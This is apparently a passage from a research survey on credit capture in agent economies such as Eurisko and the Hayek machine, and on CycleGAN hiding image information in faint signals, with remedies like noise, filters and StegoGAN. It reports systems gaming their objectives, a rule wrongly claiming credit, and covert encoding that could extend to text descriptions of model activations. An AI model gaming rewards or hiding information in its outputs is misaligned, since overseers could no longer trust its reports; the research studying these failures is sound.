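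These experiments could not test how well the economy would withstand a funder that rewarded the wrong thing, because the program that paid the reward only checked whether a stack of blocks matched the model, which was hard to game. Selling the whole puzzle to one agent at a time also avoided most disputes about ownership. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want markets in which agents own different parts of the world at once, but they leave open how to divide ownership of things the agents cannot fully observe. A market for Eurisko's thousands of units and partial discoveries would have had a similar problem.

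Kwee and colleagues had trouble reproducing a later version, Hayek4. The program built stacks of 30 blocks when they supplied five agents that Baum and Durdanovic had reported as a general solution, but it typically got stuck at five blocks when it had to find its own agents. They had changed some details, including the reward and the number of rules per agent, so their result does not refute the original, but it casts doubt on Baum and Durdanovic's statement that the economy was largely insensitive to its settings.

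Royalties had mixed results. Baum and Durdanovic added agents that wrote other agents and earned a share of those agents' profits. After a week, the system performed 30% to 50% better than a control that replaced each newly written agent with a mutated one. However, the added agents took so much computing time that the system did no better than the simpler version without them.

In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the Hayek machine using language models with different written instructions as agents. Agents bid for turns, pay the previous winner, and pay rent between tasks. The program replaces bankrupt agents with corrected versions and creates variations of rich ones. On a set of mathematics problems, the best population scored 57.0% and the average population scored 43.9%. A single agent without the restrictions that Qi and colleagues had placed on the others scored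 51.9%.

The full system averaged 52.5% on financial research questions, compared with 48.0% without auctions and 26.0% without replacing failed agents. Replacing failed agents seems to have mattered more than the auctions. Agents could not create money or alter the accounts in any of these comparisons, so the results add little to what is known about credit capture from Baum and Durdanovic's bugs.

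### Whether to protect the evaluator

Miller and Drexler objected to freezing the evaluation rules, but their proposal depends on rules of ownership and currency that no heuristic can change. The Hayek machine failed whenever those rules had a loophole. The practical choice is therefore which parts to protect, and the strongest case is for protecting the records of who did what and who owns what.

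Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* treats Lenat's remedy as an example of making the reward function inaccessible by hiding it, encrypting it or building it into the hardware. Yampolskiy expects this to work for systems less capable than people but gives three reasons why it might backfire with a superintelligent system. The system may be less capable than one with access to its reward function. It would probably break the security or get somebody else to do so. If it realised that its designers had restricted it, it might also try to influence them.

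Eurisko offers some evidence on the loss of capability. Freezing its main control loop would have removed little capability, since its attempts to rewrite that loop produced only bugs. But if all its standards had been frozen, it could not have acted on lessons from its own mistakes, such as the rule against replacing AND with OR. The other two objections are predictions about systems far more capable than Eurisko, and they apply equally to a protected currency, which also relies on security.

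Hiding the reward function has a simpler weakness, which H59 illustrates. According to Lenat, the rule changed only a record, so a formula that read that record would still have given H59 a Worth of 999, even if the formula had been hidden or encrypted.

Cao and Yang (2026) also argue against fixed evaluators in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, because the value of a new concept may become clear only in problems that nobody could state without it. The importance of entropy and the gene, for example, did not come from scoring well on an existing measure. Cao and Yang therefore want programs that can extend their own evaluators, for instance by writing new tests for new kinds of code. They see Eurisko as an early step towards this, because it could revise the heuristics it used to judge what was worth pursuing.

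Cao and Yang also use Eurisko as a warning. Real outcomes can take years to arrive, so in the meantime a program has to rely on an easily computed estimate of value, and it may learn to raise the estimate instead of the actual value. They recommend correcting the estimate whenever outcomes arrive. They also suggest keeping a new concept only if it remains useful, for example if removing it harms performance.

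That test would have caught H59. In the earlier ledger, removing rule A would lose two good conjectures, while removing rule P would lose none. But the test takes a lot of time, and Lenat could not have repeated his 1,300 hours of fleet work once for each heuristic, leaving that one out. The test can also undervalue useful rules, because if two rules could each have led to the same discovery, removing just one of them loses nothing. Cao and Yang's proposals are conceptual, and the two researchers call for controlled experiments to develop them.

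### Credit through ancestry

Current programs that search for heuristics face Lenat's problem of dividing credit, though their heuristics are usually short programs for tasks such as packing boxes or planning delivery routes. Verma, Anand and Ranu (2026), in *BALLAD*, present a method for choosing which of several language models should write the next one. Each request includes some earlier heuristics for the model to improve on. A good result may therefore owe something to the models that wrote those, and Ballad gives them credit by tracing the new heuristic's ancestry:

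credit for an ancestor = γ^d × max(0, score of the new heuristic − median of the best scores so far)

Here d is the number of generations back, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant ancestors count for less. Ancestors receive credit only from heuristics that beat the median. Credits expire after a set number of rounds. Ballad scales down the total for models it has called often, then combines it with the model's own best scores and a bonus for models it has rarely tried.

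Ballad does not conserve credit. Suppose γ is 0.5 and a new heuristic beats the median by 8 points. Each parent earns 4 points and each grandparent earns 2. With three parents and nine grandparents, the discovery produces 30 points of credit, and a larger family would produce more.

Even so, a model could not do what H59 did. The surrounding program writes the requests, scores the heuristics and keeps the database, while the model only supplies code. The program records each heuristic's ancestry from what it put in the request, and its author from which model it called. A false claim of authorship inside a heuristic would change neither record.

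Credit capture could still happen without any change to the records. Ballad credits every heuristic in a request, whether or not the new one used anything from it. If a model returned a near-copy of the best heuristic so far, the copy would score well and could appear in many later requests. The model would then earn credit for improvements that used nothing from its copy. The models do not learn from this credit, which only affects how often Ballad calls them, so a run would not train them to make such copies. But if one model happened to produce them, Ballad might call it more often than its contributions justified.

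Credit capture would probably waste calls without biasing the final choice, because Verma and colleagues choose the final heuristic by its performance on separate problems and ignore its ancestry. When they switched ancestry credit off, the average result on three tasks went from 6.134 to 6.159, where lower is better. The variation between runs was more than six times that difference, so it is not clear that ancestry credit helped.

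## The experiments that found a hidden signal in CycleGAN's images

The evidence for CycleGAN's hidden signal is much stronger than the evidence for H59, because Zhu and colleagues published their code and anyone could train the networks and look for the signal. They had also reported the first clue, which was that aerial photographs CycleGAN rebuilt from its own maps were often close to the originals, even when the networks had not trained on those photographs. Aerial photographs vary far more than maps do. A street map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree, so a network working from an ordinary map could not have got such details right.

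### The dots on the roof

Chu and colleagues trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and about 1,000 maps for 500 epochs, or passes through the data. They then used one generator, F, to turn photographs it had not trained on into maps, and the other, G, to turn those maps back into photographs, which they compared with the originals. One photograph showed a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was plain grey on F's map, but G's reconstruction had the same dots in the same places. With nearly every photograph they tried, details vanished from the map and came back in the reconstruction. The same thing happened when they trained CycleGAN on other kinds of image.

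G could not have reproduced the dots from its training alone. A network might learn that flat roofs often have dark spots, but not how the spots are arranged on one particular roof in a photograph that was not in its training data. G's only input was the map, so the map must have contained the arrangement in a form that people could not see.

Chu and colleagues found the signal using adaptive histogram equalisation, which brings out tiny differences by increasing the contrast within each small neighbourhood of an image. This revealed a fine texture in areas of F's map that had looked blank. A real map from the training set, processed the same way, did not have this extra pattern.

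The texture alone does not prove that G was using it, because generators can leave faint patterns in their output for other reasons. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021), Schwarz, Liao and Geiger found that generators which enlarge images by inserting zeros between pixels, as CycleGAN's do, tend to produce a faint checkerboard. Such a checkerboard carries no information about the source image. Chu and colleagues therefore had to test whether disturbing the texture would change what G produced.

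### How noise changes the reconstruction

They added random noise to F's maps and measured the effect with a quantity they called V:

V = E||G(Fx + z) − GFx||₁

Here x is a photograph, Fx is the map that F makes from it, and z is the noise. G rebuilds one photograph from the noisy map and another from the clean map, and V is the average difference between the two. The bars have the same meaning as in the cycle loss, and E is the average over photographs and noise. Chu and colleagues estimated V from 50 photographs. Their plotted values lie between 0 and 0.14, which suggests that they averaged the differences over pixel values, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

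They varied the noise's amplitude, ε, and its spatial correlation, σ. The amplitude was the standard deviation of the random changes. At σ = 0 each pixel in the map changed independently, while at higher values neighbouring pixels received similar changes.

With independent noise, V came close to its maximum once ε reached 3/256, or about 0.01. Ordinary image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so this noise typically changes a value by only three levels, too little for a person to notice. With the amplitude held at 0.01, V fell close to its minimum once σ reached 2. Fine-grained noise therefore did far more damage than smooth noise of the same strength.

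To see why smoothness could matter so much, suppose the hidden signal alternately raises and lowers the pixels in a row of four grey ones by one level, and G reads it from the differences between neighbouring pixels.

| Map | Pixel values | Steps between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 200, 200, 200, 200 | 0, 0, 0 |
| With the hidden signal | 201, 199, 201, 199 | −2, +2, −2 |
| Signal plus smooth noise | 204, 202, 204, 202 | −2, +2, −2 |
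| Signal plus independent noise | 203, 198, 198, 200 | −5, 0, +2 |

The smooth noise moves every pixel by three levels, more than the signal does, but leaves the steps unchanged. The independent noise moves no pixel by more than three levels but wipes out the pattern. CycleGAN's actual code is certainly more complicated, but the results for σ suggest that it had the same weakness. Chu and colleagues concluded that F had stored most of the information in a low-amplitude, high-frequency pattern, which is faint and changes rapidly from pixel to pixel.

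A simpler test supported this. When they saved F's map as a JPEG, a format that shrinks files partly by discarding fine detail, G could no longer rebuild the photograph. The map would still have looked much the same to a person.

V is limited as evidence because it compares G's output with G's earlier output. Any network that amplified small disturbances would have a high V, whether or not its input contained a message. The roof dots show that information was present, and the noise test shows that something faint and fine-grained in the map strongly influenced G. To connect these findings, Chu and colleagues needed to change the information in the photograph and see what happened to the map.

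### The added trees

Chu and colleagues edited a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, then made a second version with a tree in a different place. F produced a slightly different map for each version. Subtracting the map of the unedited photograph from each left two small patterns, one for each tree. They added both patterns to the original map and gave the result to G, which produced a photograph with both trees and no unexpected flaws, although F had never made a map of a photograph with both.

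This is roughly what would happen if each small pattern had its own separate effect on G's output:

G(Fx + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ GFx + effect of Δ′ + effect of Δ″

Mathematicians call this behaviour linear. Linearity also implies that halving Δ′ should roughly halve the change in the photograph, and Chu and colleagues confirmed numerically that the output scaled in nearly this way. Most smooth functions are close to linear for small enough changes in input, so the result is consistent with the signal being faint.

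The added trees show that G was not simply fragile. Random noise, even when too faint to see, scrambled the reconstruction. The patterns from F instead added a tree in the right place, so G's output depended on the structure of the change.

Δ′ extended far beyond the part of the map where the tree belonged. When Chu and colleagues removed the distant changes, G still drew the tree, so the nearby changes were sufficient and it is unclear what the others contributed. When they added Δ′ to the map of a different photograph, G did not always draw a tree and sometimes produced flaws instead. The effect of a pattern therefore depended on the map around it, and F had not learned a single pattern that produced a tree on every map.

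### Crafted maps

In the last experiment, Chu and colleagues left F out. They picked a target photograph x\* and an unrelated starting map, then adjusted the map's pixels by gradient descent to make G's output more like the target:

y\* = the map y that minimises ||Gy − x\*||

Faint changes to virtually any starting map could make G produce the chosen photograph. In one demonstration, G produced the same photograph from two different maps after such changes, and each altered map looked identical to its original. G therefore relied so heavily on the faint signal that the signal could override everything visible on the map.

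The altered maps are adversarial examples, inputs with small deliberate changes that make a network give a wrong or chosen output. Researchers first studied them in classifiers, the networks that decide what an image shows. A few had since attacked variational autoencoders, which compress and rebuild images. Those attacks needed noticeable changes to the input, while the changes that worked on G were invisible.

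Chu and colleagues pointed out that CycleGAN's training closely resembles this attack. The cycle loss for photographs is ||GFx − x||, the same expression with F's map in place of the crafted one and the source photograph as the target. The attack adjusts the pixels of one map, while training adjusts F so that it can produce a suitable map for any photograph in a single pass. Chu and colleagues thought it "nearly certain" that training was causing F to make adversarial maps. The crafted maps alone do not establish this, because gradient descent can find such a signal for one map without F being able to learn a general method. The successful reconstructions of new photographs make it much more likely, since they show that F had learned to put usable information into maps of scenes it had never processed.

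An attacker normally targets a network that stays the same or one whose owners are trying to make it more resistant, but CycleGAN's training adjusts G together with F. If F's maps contain a faint trace of the photograph, making G more responsive to that trace lowers the cycle loss, and F can then use an even fainter one. Chu and colleagues therefore described G as cooperating in the attack. They also measured the change needed to turn a starting map into a convincing crafted one, and found that it became smaller as training went on.

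Ordinary gradient descent is enough to explain these results, without either network planning to cooperate. Training would gradually develop a way for F to encode information that G could decode, because each improvement in the code immediately lowered the loss. None of the experiments tested for planning.

### Why the map needs extra information

A correct map omits details such as roof colour, so two photographs of the same street, one with red roofs and one with grey, should produce the same map. A network that receives only that map cannot tell which photograph it came from.

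A small invented example shows how much this costs. Suppose half of all roofs have a brightness of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, and that F draws both as the same grey. G has to give the same answer each time. If it picks a value v between the two, its average error is

½ × (v − 0.2) + ½ × (0.8 − v) = 0.3

whatever v is. If F instead makes the grey one level lighter for the brighter roofs, a change of about 0.004, G can tell the two apart and its error can fall to zero. The cycle loss counts the whole error of 0.3 but gives no penalty for the change in the grey.

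Chu and colleagues put the general point in terms of entropy, a measure of how much information it takes to pick out one item from a collection. Photographs have more entropy than maps, so it may be impossible to match every photograph with a map of its own, as a cycle loss of zero requires. CycleGAN got around this by producing many slightly different versions of what looked like the same map.

The problem also occurs in the other direction, since maps contain things that photographs lack. In *StegoGAN*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of place names, which are printed on maps but do not appear on the ground. A network that turned a map into a satellite image and back could restore the correct names of towns, even though the satellite image looked normal. Wu and colleagues argue that CycleGAN can rebuild a feature that has no counterpart in the other kind of image only by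 hiding it there.

A map can hold a surprising amount of hidden information. Zhu and colleagues used images of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel. Suppose F could shift each value by −1, 0 or +1 level. Three choices are worth log₂3, or about 1.58 bits, so the most the map could carry is

256 × 256 × 3 × 1.58 ≈ 311,600 bits ≈ 39 kilobytes

The photograph takes up about 197 kilobytes without compression, and the hidden signal could be a fifth of that size. Photographs can usually be compressed to less than a fifth of their original size with little visible loss, so changes of a single level could in principle hold a good copy of the whole photograph.

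39 kilobytes is an upper limit for this invented code, and Chu and colleagues did not measure how much information the real signal carried. F and G would have to learn a nearly perfect code to reach the limit. But F does not have to round its values to whole levels before passing them to G during training, so the real signal could use smaller steps.

The same sum helps explain the damage done by noise. Claude Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives the most information that each value can carry:

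½ × log₂(1 + average square of the signal ÷ average square of the noise)

If the shifts of −1, 0 and +1 are equally common, their average square is 2/3. Noise with a standard deviation of three levels has an average square of 9. Each value can then carry only about 0.05 bits, and the whole map about 1.3 kilobytes, a thirtieth of the original amount. Storing even that much would require a code that survives noise, and nothing in CycleGAN's training favored such a code in F and G.

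### Why the signal is faint

The adversarial loss helps explain why people couldn't see the extra information. F could have lowered the cycle loss just as well by drawing black dots on the grey roof. But real maps do not have dotted roofs, so the map discriminator could have learned to recognise F's maps as fakes, which would have raised F's adversarial loss. Training therefore favoured ways of recording the dots that G could decode without the discriminator detecting them.

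The hidden signal is hard for the discriminator to detect because, as Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) point out in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs*, it never compares a real and a generated image of the same content. If it had a clean map of the same street beside F's map, a difference of one or two levels would be easy to find. Without one, it has to learn what all real maps have in common and judge whether a faint texture departs from that.

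Experiments by Schwarz and colleagues suggest a further reason the signal escaped notice. Other researchers had proposed that discriminators are poor at detecting fine detail. To test this, Schwarz and colleagues made artificial images in which coarse and fine patterns were equally strong, and used a discriminator to guide the pixels of fake images towards them. The fakes acquired both kinds of pattern at about the same rate. The discriminator handled weak patterns badly, whatever their scale. Fine patterns are usually the weak ones in natural photographs, which had made fineness look like the problem. These discriminators differed from CycleGAN's, and the study was not looking for hidden messages, but its finding is consistent with the signal being missed because it was faint.

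F probably used fine detail because the map consists mostly of large, smooth areas. A smooth signal, such as a slight change of shade across a whole neighbourhood, could also be faint, but G would have trouble separating it from ordinary differences between one map and another. Any network that compares neighbouring pixels can easily detect a fine pattern on a flat grey area. A fine pattern can also carry far more information, since nearly every pixel can differ from the next.

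*Your Secrets Are Showing* (2026) compares 11 networks deliberately trained to hide one image inside another, using 83,050 images with hidden content. Subtracting the original image from each one left only the changes the network had made, and for most of the networks these were concentrated in medium and fine detail. The similarity to CycleGAN suggests that its signal ended up where hidden information fits most easily, though nobody had intended CycleGAN to hide anything.

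During training, only the discriminator scored how F's maps looked. Nothing rewarded hiding information from people, who judged only the finished networks. They missed the signal because a change of a few levels is too small for human eyes to see. The discriminator missed it too, but a standard contrast routine exposed the texture, so a better-trained discriminator might have learned to detect it. F would then have needed another way to pass on the information, or the cycle loss would have been higher.

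### The same effect in other images

Chu and colleagues reported numbers for only one kind of image, but other groups soon found the effect elsewhere. In *Augmented CycleGAN* (2018), Almahairi, Rajeswar and colleagues used almost 50,000 photographs of shoes and outline drawings of them. An outline has no colour, so one drawing could match many different shoes. The researchers gave the generators an extra random input meant to let a single drawing produce a variety of shoes.

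The shoes varied when Almahairi and colleagues used real drawings. When they used drawings that CycleGAN had made from photographs, the generator produced the same shoe for all five random inputs they tried, so something in the generated drawing had already determined the colour. The generator was the same in both cases and only the source of the drawing changed, which is a useful control that the map experiments lacked. They also repeated the noise test, and the errors in the rebuilt shoes grew as they added more noise to the drawings.

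Bashkirova and colleagues tested the information argument more directly by comparing the two directions of translation between scenes from a driving video game and label maps in flat colours. If the argument is right, a hidden signal should appear when a detailed scene is turned into a label map and back. Little or none should appear when a label map is turned into a scene and back, because the scene can show everything the labels contain.

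CycleGAN's results matched this prediction. When Bashkirova and colleagues added noise to the label map in the middle of the first cycle, the error rose steeply, then levelled off once the noise reached an amplitude of about 10 levels out of 256. In the second cycle, the error grew in proportion to the noise. The levelling-off point was higher than the three levels in the map experiments, so the strength of the signal seems to vary with the images and the training.

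They also erased the signal while keeping the visible picture. Real label maps use only a few colours, so they replaced every colour in CycleGAN's label map with the nearest permitted one, which removed small deviations without changing the labels. Reconstructions from these cleaned maps were worse for both the game scenes and aerial photographs. Noise can disrupt a network for many reasons, but this test removes only deviations that should not have been in the map.

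Two of their results fit this explanation less well. UNIT, another translation system they tested, was very sensitive to noise even in the direction where no information needed to be hidden. They also trained CycleGAN to replace one computer-generated actor with another who performed the same actions against the same background. Each image should have had exactly one counterpart, yet CycleGAN again showed signs of a hidden signal. The main evidence for this was sensitivity to noise, which the UNIT result makes less convincing.

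Microscopy provides a clearer exception. In *Focus on Content not Noise*, Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) used CycleGAN to turn masks, simple images that mark the positions of cell nuclei, into realistic microscope images. In one severe case, the generated image showed only one nucleus, but CycleGAN rebuilt almost the entire mask from it. Increasing the contrast revealed a pattern in the parts of generated images that looked empty, as it had with the maps.

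A mask contains less information than a microscope image, so CycleGAN could have preserved all of the mask's information by drawing the nuclei. Utz and colleagues suggest that training put little pressure on it to do so. A microscope image with fewer nuclei still looks real, so leaving some out hardly affected the discriminator's output. The cycle loss did not require visible nuclei either, as long as the second generator could recover the mask. Differences in information explain why CycleGAN had to hide something to rebuild an aerial photograph, but it can also hide information that it could have shown openly.

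These failures are easy to exaggerate. Chu and colleagues wrote that CycleGAN was still successful at learning to translate, and Zhu and colleagues' tests on city streets support them. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) include the maps in a collection of surprising AI behaviour, as an example of gaming an objective outside reinforcement learning. They write that the hidden signal let the generator satisfy the cycle requirement without learning the intended translation. They also write that the dots were stored in the grey patch where the roof had been, but Chu and colleagues did not trace where the dots were stored.

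The hidden signal made the cycle loss unreliable as a check on the translation. In one of Bashkirova and colleagues' game scenes, CycleGAN labelled a car as part building and part tree, then rebuilt the car perfectly. The cycle loss for that car would have been close to zero, the same as if the label had been right.

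## What happened when researchers blocked or rerouted the hidden signal

Chu and colleagues concluded in 2017 that CycleGAN rebuilds photographs from a faint code in its maps. If so, disrupting that code during training should change what the networks do. They might put the information into the visible picture, as the designers had hoped, develop a sturdier code that survives the disruption, or rebuild the photographs less well. Later experiments with noise, filters and separate routes for the missing information found some evidence of each.

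### Noise and a second discriminator

Bashkirova and colleagues tried two changes to CycleGAN's training. The first was to add random noise to each generated map before the second generator received it:

noisy cycle loss = ||G(Fx + noise) − x||

A hidden signal much weaker than the added noise can no longer lower the reconstruction loss, so training is unlikely to produce one. The researchers chose the weakest noise that removed details such as road texture from the reconstruction, about 8 levels out of 256.

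The second change was an extra discriminator that received a photograph and its reconstruction in random order and had to guess which was real. Unlike CycleGAN's own discriminators, it could compare two images of the same scene. It isn't obvious why this should discourage hiding, since a perfect reconstruction would fool the new discriminator too. Part of its effect may have come from reducing the weight on the cycle loss, which the researchers cut from 10 to 2 or less in these runs.

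The researchers measured the hidden signal with their palette test, which removes stray colours from a generated map. The "gap" below is how much removing those colours raised the reconstruction error.

| System | Label accuracy, game scenes | Gap, game scenes | Label accuracy, aerial photographs | Gap, aerial photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 22.6% | 27.4 | 23.3% | 21.8 |
| CycleGAN with noise | 24.0% | 9.2 | 24.2% | 12.3 |
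| CycleGAN with extra discriminator | 23.7% | 11.4 | 24.1% | 7.5 |
| UNIT | 7.5% | 6.4 | 21.2% | 19.6 |

Both changes shrank the gap considerably, which supports the 2017 explanation. The clearest evidence is from the noise run on aerial photographs, where the gap fell from 21.8 to 12.3 even though the cycle loss kept its usual weight of 10. But accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, so the hidden signal was not the main reason for CycleGAN's labelling errors. A system trained on matched pairs reached 40.4% accuracy on the game scenes. UNIT had a smaller gap on those scenes than any of the three CycleGAN versions but far worse labels, so a small gap does not mean a translation is good.

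Noise helped more in the actor-replacement task, where the average squared error of the translated images fell from 32.5 to 22.2. In that task the network could show all the information openly, and blocking the hidden signal seems to have pushed it towards showing the information that way.

Information can also travel in visible but wrong labels. The training scenes contained no white and green truck. When one appeared in a test, the version with the extra discriminator labelled the green part as vegetation and the white part as building. The second generator then produced a rough likeness of the truck from these wrong labels, which a person could see, unlike the hidden signal.

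### Coarser label values

Löhdefink and Fingscheidt (2022), in *Improving Performance of Semantic Segmentation CycleGANs by Noise Injection*, used 2,975 labelled photographs of city streets. Their first network, unlike its counterpart in the original CycleGAN, also learned from the correct labels for each photograph. It gave every pixel 20 numbers, one per class, and a second network rebuilt the photograph from them. During training, the researchers either added noise to these numbers or rounded them to a few permitted levels.

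In the next table, label overlap is the stricter, region-based measure from Zhu and colleagues' street-scene tests. Reconstruction quality is in decibels. Higher is better, and a drop of one decibel means about 26% more squared error.

| Change to the label values | Label overlap | Reconstruction quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4% | 25.37 |
| Best level of random noise | 42.1% | 24.96 |
| Rounded to 16 levels | 43.3% | 25.54 |
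| Rounded to 4 levels | 45.1% | 25.30 |
| Rounded to 2 levels | 7.7% | 24.38 |

The labelling network scored 40.2% when it trained alone. Adding the reconstruction task lowered its score slightly, but with rounding as well, it scored almost five points higher than it had alone. With rounding to four levels, the network began to recognise traffic signs, buses and trains, which it had missed before.

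Löhdefink and Fingscheidt took the better labels as a sign that they had effectively prevented the hidden signal. That is open to doubt, because the second network reconstructed the photographs almost exactly as well as before. It may have become better at generating street images from labels alone. But rounding removed the faintest differences and still left ample room for a code that used larger ones. Each number could take four levels, which carry 2 bits, so the 20 numbers for each pixel could hold up to 40 bits, while an uncompressed colour photograph uses 24 bits per pixel.

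The two-level run also suggests a hidden code. Its labels were nearly useless, yet its reconstructions were only about one decibel worse. This would be strong evidence of a code if the label score came from the unrounded numbers. If it came from the rounded ones, ties between classes could explain the low score, since two levels cannot rank 20 classes.

### Filters and missing nuclei

*Reducing Steganography In Cycle-consistency GANs* (Porav, Musat and Newman, 2019) placed an image denoiser between the two generators because the hidden signal resembles noise. The modified system turned daytime driving scenes into night-time ones to train a segmentation network, which labels the regions of an image. That network performed better when trained on these images than on images from an ordinary CycleGAN or two other translation systems.

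Utz and colleagues compared a denoiser, random noise and their own filter on microscope images of cell nuclei. They wanted to produce labelled training images without marking nuclei by hand, so they made CycleGAN's input masks from random ellipses. Their filter expressed each image as a sum of wave patterns and removed the finest half. They applied it only to the copy that the second generator used to rebuild the mask, while the discriminator still judged the unfiltered image.

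They then trained StarDist, a network that finds nuclei, on the generated images and the rebuilt masks, and tested it on real images. The F1 score combines the share of StarDist's detections that were correct with the share of real nuclei it found. The two columns show the F1 score when a detected nucleus must overlap the true one by at least 50% or 75% to count as correct.

| Training images from | F1, 50% overlap | F1, 75% overlap |
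|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 68.6% | 43.3% |
| CycleGAN with filter | 74.0% | 67.4% |
| CycleGAN with denoiser | 74.7% | 62.4% |
| CycleGAN with noise | 50.3% | 44.5% |

The noise results varied widely between the three runs, with a standard deviation of 37 points in the first column, probably because noise made training unstable. On a second, more uniform set of nuclei, the filter made less difference, raising the first score from 92.1% to 94.1%.

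Even with the filter, the generated images still left out or moved nuclei from the original masks. But the rebuilt masks now showed the nuclei that were visible in the images. CycleGAN's rebuilt masks had included nuclei that nobody could see, and StarDist had learned from those false labels. The denoiser reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

### A separate route for the missing information

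Chu and colleagues had suggested giving the leftover information a channel of its own, so that the networks would not need to hide it in the picture. Almahairi and colleagues built a version of this for shoes and outline drawings. A third network, E, compares the photograph with the generated drawing and writes down what the drawing lacks, such as colour, in a short list of numbers. The second generator receives both:

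cycle loss = ||G(Fx, E(x, Fx)) − x||

Another discriminator pushes these lists to resemble random samples from a standard distribution, so anyone can sample a new list and get a plausible new shoe from the same drawing.

The new system relied less on information hidden in the drawings. When Almahairi and colleagues added noise to the drawings, the rebuilt shoes suffered less than those from the version with random inputs but no E. The new system also produced a variety of shoes from one of its own drawings, while the other version produced the same shoe every time. The researchers also searched for the list of numbers that would best reproduce a particular shoe from a real drawing. The average error was 0.070 with E and 0.079 without it.

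A separate channel for the hidden signal can also absorb too much information. *DSA-CycleGAN* (Nisar, Feuerhake and Lampert, 2026) tested several remedies on kidney tissue from ten patients. Laboratories stain thin slices of tissue to bring out different features, and labelling images in every stain is expensive. The researchers therefore trained a segmentation network on one stain, PAS, and used CycleGAN to translate images in other stains into PAS. The network then had to find glomeruli, the kidney's filtering units, in the translated images.

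Some of the other stains show tissue broadly, as PAS does. Immunostains mark a few specific features that PAS generally does not reveal, so CycleGAN has to hide the markings in the PAS image it generates to rebuild the original. The scores below are F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Broad stains | Immunostains | Immunostain images from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.852 | 0.695 | 0.877 |
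| Extra channel | 0.867 | 0.652 | 0.778 |
| Noise | 0.872 | 0.709 | 0.886 |
| DSA-CycleGAN | 0.856 | 0.730 | 0.891 |

The extra channel made results worse for immunostains, although it should have helped most there because those translations require CycleGAN to hide the most information. Nisar and colleagues found that the channel contained the markings but also features useful for recognising glomeruli, which belonged in the PAS image. The cycle loss does not distinguish between information that must be moved out of the image and information that could stay in it.

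DSA-CycleGAN, the paper's own method, adds a new evaluator that passes real and translated PAS images through a trained segmentation network, records the average response of each filter, and penalises differences between the two sets of averages. This improved the immunostain results by 0.035. The final test also used networks trained to segment PAS images, so some of the gain may come from making images that suit this kind of network. Adding noise worked better for the broad stains and is much simpler.

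### How StegoGAN uses the signal

Image translation systems can also add features that are absent from the original image. If 60% of the real images in the target collection contain tumours, the discriminator can learn to associate tumours with real images, and the generator can then make its output more likely to pass as real by adding tumours to scans of healthy people. The cycle loss does little to prevent this, because a hidden signal can still carry the information the second generator needs to reconstruct the original.

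Wu and colleagues designed StegoGAN to turn the signal against this problem. Whatever CycleGAN would have to hide on a round trip is likely to be something that the other kind of image lacks, and therefore something the generator should not add. With aerial photographs and maps that have printed place names, training works as follows:

1. The first layers of the map-to-photograph generator turn a real map into numerical features. A small network, M, scores each feature from 0 (photographs have a counterpart) to 1 (they do not) and splits the features accordingly.
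2. The remaining layers draw a photograph using only the features with a counterpart.
3. StegoGAN adds faint noise to this photograph, which destroys any names hidden in its pixels. The photograph-to-map generator then receives the noisy photograph and, separately, the features that M set aside. It can restore the names only from those features, so training pushes M to put the names there.
4. The same generator turns a real aerial photograph into a map twice. One version also receives the features set aside from the real map, so it can satisfy the discriminator with existing names instead of invented ones. The other version receives no such features.
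5. A further loss makes the two maps agree wherever M found no unmatched content.

After training, people use only the version without the added features. A penalty also discourages M from setting too much aside. When Wu and colleagues removed the penalty, the average error on Google's maps rose from 22.7 to 26.7 and the results looked much less like real maps. Without the penalty, the side route could carry all the information, leaving the main translation little to learn.

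On 900 French aerial photographs, StegoGAN matched the correct map to within two colour levels for 66.1% of pixels, compared with 15.1% for CycleGAN and 54.5% for the best competing method. On Google's maps, it drew no false highways even when 65% of the training maps contained highways. On 335 scans of healthy brains, a tumour detector marked 1.1 of every 10,000 pixels in StegoGAN's images, compared with 21.9 in CycleGAN's.

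Contrastive Unpaired Translation (CUT), another system in that test, compares patches of the source and the translation instead of rebuilding the source, so it has no cycle loss that a hidden signal could satisfy. It still produced 17.0 false tumour pixels per 10,000. Removing the cycle loss therefore does not stop a generator from adding false features that help its output pass the discriminator.

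In the brain experiment, tumours had no counterpart in the source collection only because Wu and colleagues had left out patients with tumours. They also left these patients out of the test, so it could not show whether StegoGAN would erase a real tumour. On the French maps, the areas M marked covered 81% of the text, but only about a quarter of what it marked was text. M also set aside rivers and highways, which aerial photographs do show. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as having no counterpart is subjective, and that users have to adjust the penalty for each task.

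### Image translation in 2025 and 2026

The hidden signal can do damage without anyone looking at it. In the kidney and microscopy experiments, the images looked realistic but caused other networks to miss structures or learn from false labels. *HistDiT*, a 2026 paper on virtual staining, warned that a single misplaced nucleus might contribute to a misdiagnosis. *CycleGAN for virtual stain transfer* found that the outputs of different translation systems differed from one another and from real samples, and cautioned that visual inspection could mislead.

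CycleGAN remains in use despite these problems. *An Example for Domain Adaptation Using CycleGAN* (2026) calls it the most common choice for adapting images from one domain to another, mainly because it doesn't need matched pairs of images. The paper also says that CUT invents fewer features and preserves tissue better. Other researchers have moved to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small steps.

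Changing the type of generator doesn't necessarily remove the incentive to hide information. *CycleDiff* (2025) combines two diffusion models with a translator that must still satisfy cycle consistency. If one side of such a system contains less information than the other, a faint code could again lower the loss. The palette and noise tests would be worth repeating on such systems, because CycleGAN produced realistic pictures and accurate reconstructions even while it was hiding information.

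### When the middle step is text

The same loop can use text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studies systems in which one model describes a language model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text, and another rebuilds the activations from the description. Researchers want to learn from the description what the language model is representing. But the second model only needs to be able to decode the description, which could encode the activations in some way other than the ordinary meaning of its words.

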